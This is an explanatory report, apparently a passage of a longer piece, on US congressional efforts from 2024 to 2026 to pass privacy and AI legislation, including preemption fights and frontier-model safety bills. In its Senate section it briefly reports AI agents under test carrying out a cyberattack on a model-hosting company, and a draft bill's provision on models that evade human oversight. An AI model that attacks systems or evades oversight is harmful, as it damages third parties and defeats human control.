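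Lawmakers probably dropped the AI sections as part of a trade. Joe Jones of the IAPP called it "horse trading" in The Record's *With protections against AI bias removed*, and said that adding too much to a bill can delay or derail it. The trade went badly because the bill lost its allies among civil rights groups but kept the private right of action, so the Republicans who most disliked the bill still had their reason to oppose it.

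### Could it still be a foundation for AI rules?

By the spring of 2024, McMorris Rodgers was putting less emphasis on the link to AI. She did not mention the link in her speech at the May markup, *Chair Rodgers Opening Remarks at Innovation, Data, and Commerce Subcommittee Markup* (House Energy and Commerce Committee, 2024). She still called the bill a foundation, but now for rules to protect children online.

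Removing the AI sections was consistent with a strict privacy-first position, under which Congress should settle privacy before AI and a privacy bill does not need AI rules. Jones expected the deleted language to return in other legislation. H.R. 8818 would still have limited the personal data that companies could feed into their systems. The IAPP's *A view from DC* noted that the bill kept data minimization and the universal tools for opting out and deleting data.

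But the bill was a weaker foundation than the ADPPA for three reasons.

First, the bill no longer covered decisions made using personal data. A company could collect data properly and with consent, then use it in a model that treated people unfairly. Pallone had argued in 2023 that the "bedrock" of AI regulation had to include algorithmic accountability, but he now sponsored a bill without it.

Second, a new exemption covered data on personal devices. Eric Null of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, said that data minimization, opt-outs and transparency would not apply to data processed on a device. An AI model running on a phone could, for example, build a profile of the owner from their messages. The Lawyers' Committee expected the gap to grow as more AI ran on devices.

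Third, the deletion made the bill's effect on state AI rules harder to predict. H.R. 8818 would have displaced only state laws on matters it covered. Colorado had passed a broad law on AI in consequential decisions in May 2024, and removing the algorithm sections made that law more likely to survive, which would have made a single national rule for AI more distant. Some state privacy laws also let people opt out of automated decisions, and the April draft had tried to match them. If courts had found that H.R. 8818 displaced those laws in full, people in those states would have lost that right without a federal replacement.

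### The Senate hearing in July

On July 11, two weeks after the cancellation, the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on privacy and AI. Cantwell again linked the two, arguing that AI made a privacy law more urgent because it gave companies new ways to exploit personal data and more reason to collect it.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, gave the most useful version of this argument. He said AI can infer sensitive facts from ordinary data. A store might work out that a customer is pregnant from a change in what she buys, even though no single purchase is sensitive. This is a problem for any law that gives extra protection only to a fixed list of sensitive data, because a company can collect harmless-looking data and infer the sensitive facts from it.

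H.R. 8818 partly dealt with this by treating inferences about a person as personal data. It exempted inferences drawn from public sources, unless they revealed something sensitive. Calo's argument is stronger support for the claim that privacy law matters for AI than most of what the House committee heard in 2023. It also suggests that a privacy law has to regulate what systems do with data after collecting it, which makes it hard to write one while leaving AI for later.

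Ted Cruz of Texas, the committee's senior Republican, opposed the bill. He objected to private lawsuits and to more power for the FTC, and he worried that strict rules would hold back American technology companies. He was the only leader of the two committees who did not support the 2024 bill, as Cantwell had been with the 2022 bill. Even if House leaders had allowed a vote, the bill would still have struggled in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster and Democrats could not have passed it alone.

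### The narrower law that passed

Congress did pass one data law that year. Pallone and McMorris Rodgers sponsored the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act, H.R. 7520. The House approved it 414-0 on March 20, and Congress then included it in a foreign aid package that President Biden signed on April 24. The act bars data brokers from selling or otherwise providing Americans' sensitive data, such as health records and precise location, to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies those countries control.

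The act avoided both disputes that stopped the larger bills. Only the FTC can enforce it, so it creates no private right of action, and it does not displace state privacy laws. It does little about the use of data inside the United States. A broker may still sell location records to an American company that trains AI models, even if it may not sell them to a Chinese company.

H.R. 8818 never received a committee vote. It expired when the Congress ended on January 3, 2025, and McMorris Rodgers left the House the same day. Brett Guthrie, who had led the health subcommittee, succeeded her as committee chair.

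## Separate privacy and AI bills in Congress, 2025 to 2026

Brett Guthrie started over on privacy, with Republicans only. In February 2025, a month after he became chair, he and the committee's vice chair, John Joyce of Pennsylvania, set up a working group of nine Republicans, among them Obernolte, to write a comprehensive privacy bill. The group asked for public comments, including on how a privacy law should deal with state AI laws, and received more than 250 responses. Joyce later said that one of its tasks was to find a bill that could "earn consensus among committee Republicans". Seeking Republican agreement first was sensible after Republican leaders had stopped the APRA in 2024, but it put off the problem of winning Democratic votes.

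### The proposed ban on enforcing state AI laws

In May 2025, without waiting for the group's bill, the committee added a clause to the Republicans' budget bill that would have stopped states and cities for ten years from enforcing most laws on AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The committee approved its part of the budget bill 30-24 on May 14, and the House passed the whole bill 215-214 on May 22.

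Supporters pointed to the hundreds of AI bills in state legislatures and argued that a pause would let Congress write one set of rules before companies had to follow fifty. Democrats objected that the clause contained no federal rules to replace the state ones, so people could have gone ten years with neither. Schakowsky called the clause a gift to large technology companies. Forty attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to drop it.

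The ban partly fits McMorris Rodgers's position, because it put no new duties on AI developers and she had wanted few. But it would have settled a large question of AI policy while the privacy bill was still at the comment stage. It would probably also have weakened privacy protection by suspending the rules in most state privacy laws that let people opt out of some automated decisions about them. Those rules single out automated systems, and no federal right would have replaced them.

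Budget bills can pass the Senate with a simple majority, but their provisions must affect federal spending or revenue. Cruz, now chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with him and then withdrew her support. She said Congress could not block state laws until it had passed a children's online safety law and a privacy framework. On July 1 the Senate voted 99-1 to remove the ban.

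Blackburn argued for a narrower version of the privacy-first position. She wanted Congress to pass a privacy law before it took away state protections, rather than before it passed any AI rules. This is easier to defend, because removing state protections first would take away rights people already have.

By November, Republicans were looking for another way to block the state laws, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They considered adding a ban to the annual defense bill, but it passed without one. In December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so supporters of a national rule still needed Congress.

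### The SECURE Data Act

After 15 months, Joyce's group produced the SECURE Data Act, H.R. 8413. The consumer protection subcommittee held a hearing on it on June 3, 2026. Bilirakis, who had sponsored both the ADPPA and the APRA, chaired the hearing and supported the new bill. Pallone and Schakowsky, his partners on the earlier two bills, opposed it.

The bill would let people see, correct and delete their data, and opt out of its sale and of targeted advertising. Companies would need consent to process sensitive data. Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) sets out most of its other terms, which differ from the APRA's on all the main disputes:

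| | APRA as introduced (H.R. 8818, 2024) | SECURE Data Act (H.R. 8413, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Data minimization | Data needed for what the person requested, or for a purpose listed in the bill | Data "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary" for purposes the company has disclosed |
| Preemption | State laws on matters the bill covered, with sixteen kinds of exception | State laws related to the bill's provisions |
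| Private right of action | Yes, for some violations | No; the FTC and state attorneys general enforce |
| Algorithms | No AI sections, after lawmakers removed them | Right to opt out of profiling used for decisions with a legal effect |

Under the APRA's minimization rule, Congress would have chosen the permitted purposes, while the similar-sounding rule in the SECURE Data Act lets each company choose its own and list them in its privacy policy. At the hearing, Caitriona Fitzgerald of EPIC, the privacy group that had urged a quick vote on the ADPPA in 2022, gave the example of the scheduling app she has to download for every soccer team her eight-year-old son joins. If the app's terms allow the company to train AI on her data, she must either accept them or keep him off the team. Under the APRA, the company would have had to show that the training was necessary to run the app or fell within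 a purpose listed in the bill.

Some Republicans had doubts about consent too. Kat Cammack of Florida wanted companies to ask before sharing anyone's data. Cliff Bentz of Oregon said he often scrolls quickly through policies and clicks "yes", which illustrates Fitzgerald's complaint about relying on disclosure.

The preemption clause is also broader than it may look. Courts have read similar wording in the federal employee benefits law to override state laws only indirectly connected to benefit plans. Pallone said the bill would invalidate state laws on wiretapping, robocalls, data breaches, civil rights and children's online safety, and Fitzgerald said EPIC had listed hundreds of laws it could override. Those are opponents' readings, and courts might interpret the clause more narrowly. But state rules on how AI systems use personal data would be an obvious target for a legal challenge, so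 this privacy bill could decide part of the dispute over state AI laws.

The Republican bill includes an opt-out for algorithmic decisions, which H.R. 8818 did not. Virginia's privacy law, the model for many other state laws, has a similar opt-out that covers decisions on housing, jobs, credit and health care. If courts read the federal bill the same way, the woman refused an apartment in the earlier example could object to the landlord's scoring software, as long as the bill covered the landlord and she knew about the software. Pallone told the hearing that the earlier compromises had "included algorithmic accountability measures". The ADPPA and the first two APRA drafts did include them, but the version he introduced did not.

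#### What supporters and EPIC said

Supporters mainly argued that the states had already worked out an answer. Kate Goodloe of BSA, the software trade group, said 22 states had passed comprehensive privacy laws and 21 of them shared the same basic structure, which the bill copied. Ashli Watts of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce said Kentucky's legislature had passed its version unanimously and a Democratic governor had signed it. She added that every state with this kind of law had chosen not to allow private lawsuits. Their testimony is transcribed in Hendrix (2026), *House Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Hosts Hearing*.

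Watts also said that a patchwork of state laws could cost the economy as much as $1 trillion, including $200 billion for small businesses. The figures match a 2022 estimate by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. That estimate covered ten years and assumed that all 50 states would pass their own laws. The figures are hard to reconcile with Goodloe's point that 21 of the existing laws are "remarkably consistent". Goodloe argued more convincingly that the consistency may not last, because states have already amended these laws at least 30 times.

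Fitzgerald disputed that the state laws were a success. She said technology companies had written the original draft in Washington State, where it failed, then taken it to Virginia and other states so they could one day present it to Congress as a consensus. Guthrie replied that the committee had not written its bill that way, and that the group had met with hundreds of people. Both can be right, since the group could have consulted widely and still started from a text that companies had shaped.

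She also said that without private lawsuits, a person whose data deletion request goes unanswered would have no remedy, because the FTC and attorneys general do not take individual cases. Tyler Bridegan, who had led privacy enforcement for the Texas attorney general, was more optimistic. He thought a uniform law that many agencies could enforce together would push companies to comply, and noted that over half the states still had no protection for sensitive data.

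Whether the bill is an improvement therefore depends partly on where someone lives. A person in a state without a privacy law would gain rights, though weaker ones than the APRA offered. A Californian could lose the right to have all data brokers delete their records with one request, and a Marylander could lose a ban on selling sensitive data. EPIC concluded that passing the bill would be worse than having no federal privacy law.

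That is a problem for the privacy-first position, which makes a comprehensive privacy law the foundation but sets no minimum strength for it. Guthrie repeated the economic half of McMorris Rodgers's case, telling the hearing, "We're competing with China to innovate." But he, Bilirakis and Joyce did not mention AI in their opening statements. Pallone said in his that AI would increase companies' incentives to gather personal data, and that strong privacy guarantees were "more important than ever".

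The bill dropped private lawsuits, which removed the reason House Republican leaders had given for stopping the APRA. But the change also lost the Democratic support the bill would probably need to get 60 votes in the Senate. Goodloe, a supporter, told the subcommittee that any privacy bill would need support from both parties to become law.

### AI bills that do not wait for privacy

The day after the privacy hearing, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat on the same committee, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Four other House members, two from each party, joined them. The 269-page draft dealt mainly with the most advanced AI systems, known as "frontier" models, and with AI's effects on workers.

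Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish a plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risk. The draft defined this as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. The plan would have to cover how the company protects its models from theft and what it would do if a model it used internally evaded human oversight. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

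In exchange, the draft would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still regulate how people and companies use AI, so the proposal was much narrower than the 2025 ban. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office said the draft would displace a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. It would also move the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level, where state attorneys general could still enforce the standards.

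The lack of a federal privacy law matters most for the California training-data law, which requires developers to disclose, among other things, whether their training data include personal information. The draft would have suspended this law, one of the few that addressed the 2023 complaint by McMorris Rodgers's spokesman about companies secretly feeding people's data into AI.

The AI bill raised the same dispute over state law as the privacy bills. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor into a ceiling. California's attorney general had used the same metaphor against the ADPPA in 2022.

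On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and the same four colleagues introduced the proposal's safety provisions as a narrower, separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It would require model developers to report serious incidents, assess catastrophic risks and undergo independent audits, with duties that vary by the developer's size. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), coverage depends on spending on AI research and development, which is meant to spare startups. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organization that works on AI auditing, had been worried about the June draft but called the new bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date, partly because it preempted less. Her statement appears on Capitol Releases, a site that collects congressional press releases.

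#### The Senate talks

The Senate's effort began after two events. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Then Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that the race to build self-improving models could lead to human extinction. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, cites a report that the resignation was the main reason for talks between Cruz, Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican leader, John Thune. OpenAI was lobbying for mandatory federal safety rules.

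The negotiators discussed a "duty of care", a legal obligation on AI developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could ask a company to prove it was taking those steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that the draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. In a September 16 letter, Carson's group and other organizations asked senators to set binding safety standards, require independent audits, and let states add stricter rules (ARI, 2026).

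By the end of September the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold that the parties had no agreement and that any markup would have to wait for the "lame duck" session between the November election and the new Congress (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

None of these three AI proposals depends on a privacy law. The events that pushed Congress toward AI legislation in 2026 mostly had little to do with personal data, and a data minimization rule would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. That makes it much harder to argue that AI rules should wait for a privacy law.

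### Where the bills stood in December 2026

None of the bills had become law by early December. The SECURE Data Act had a subcommittee hearing in June. The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House Science Committee on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action as of September. That month, Trahan, Obernolte and eight colleagues urged House leaders to move AI bills immediately. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act was a discussion draft, and the Senate negotiators had hoped to introduce their bill in September but missed that date.

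Narrower privacy bills fared somewhat better. Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (2026) reported that in June, House members from both parties agreed on changes to a children's online safety bill, including provisions on privacy and data brokers. On September 1, a subcommittee approved a separate bill by Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act. The subcommittee had replaced the bill's ban on children's use of social media with a parental consent rule for data.

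The bills will expire with this Congress on January 3, 2027. Smith (2026) writes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that Democrats will then control both chambers. The SECURE Data Act is therefore unlikely to return in its present form. Stricter AI rules will have more support, but they would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects this to favor lighter rules.

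Few of the lawmakers involved still argue that Congress should pass a privacy law before AI rules, as McMorris Rodgers proposed. Pallone and EPIC still say that AI makes a privacy law more urgent, but that argument does not require AI bills to wait. Obernolte, who argued for privacy first with McMorris Rodgers in 2023, helped with the privacy bill while leading the House's AI bills.
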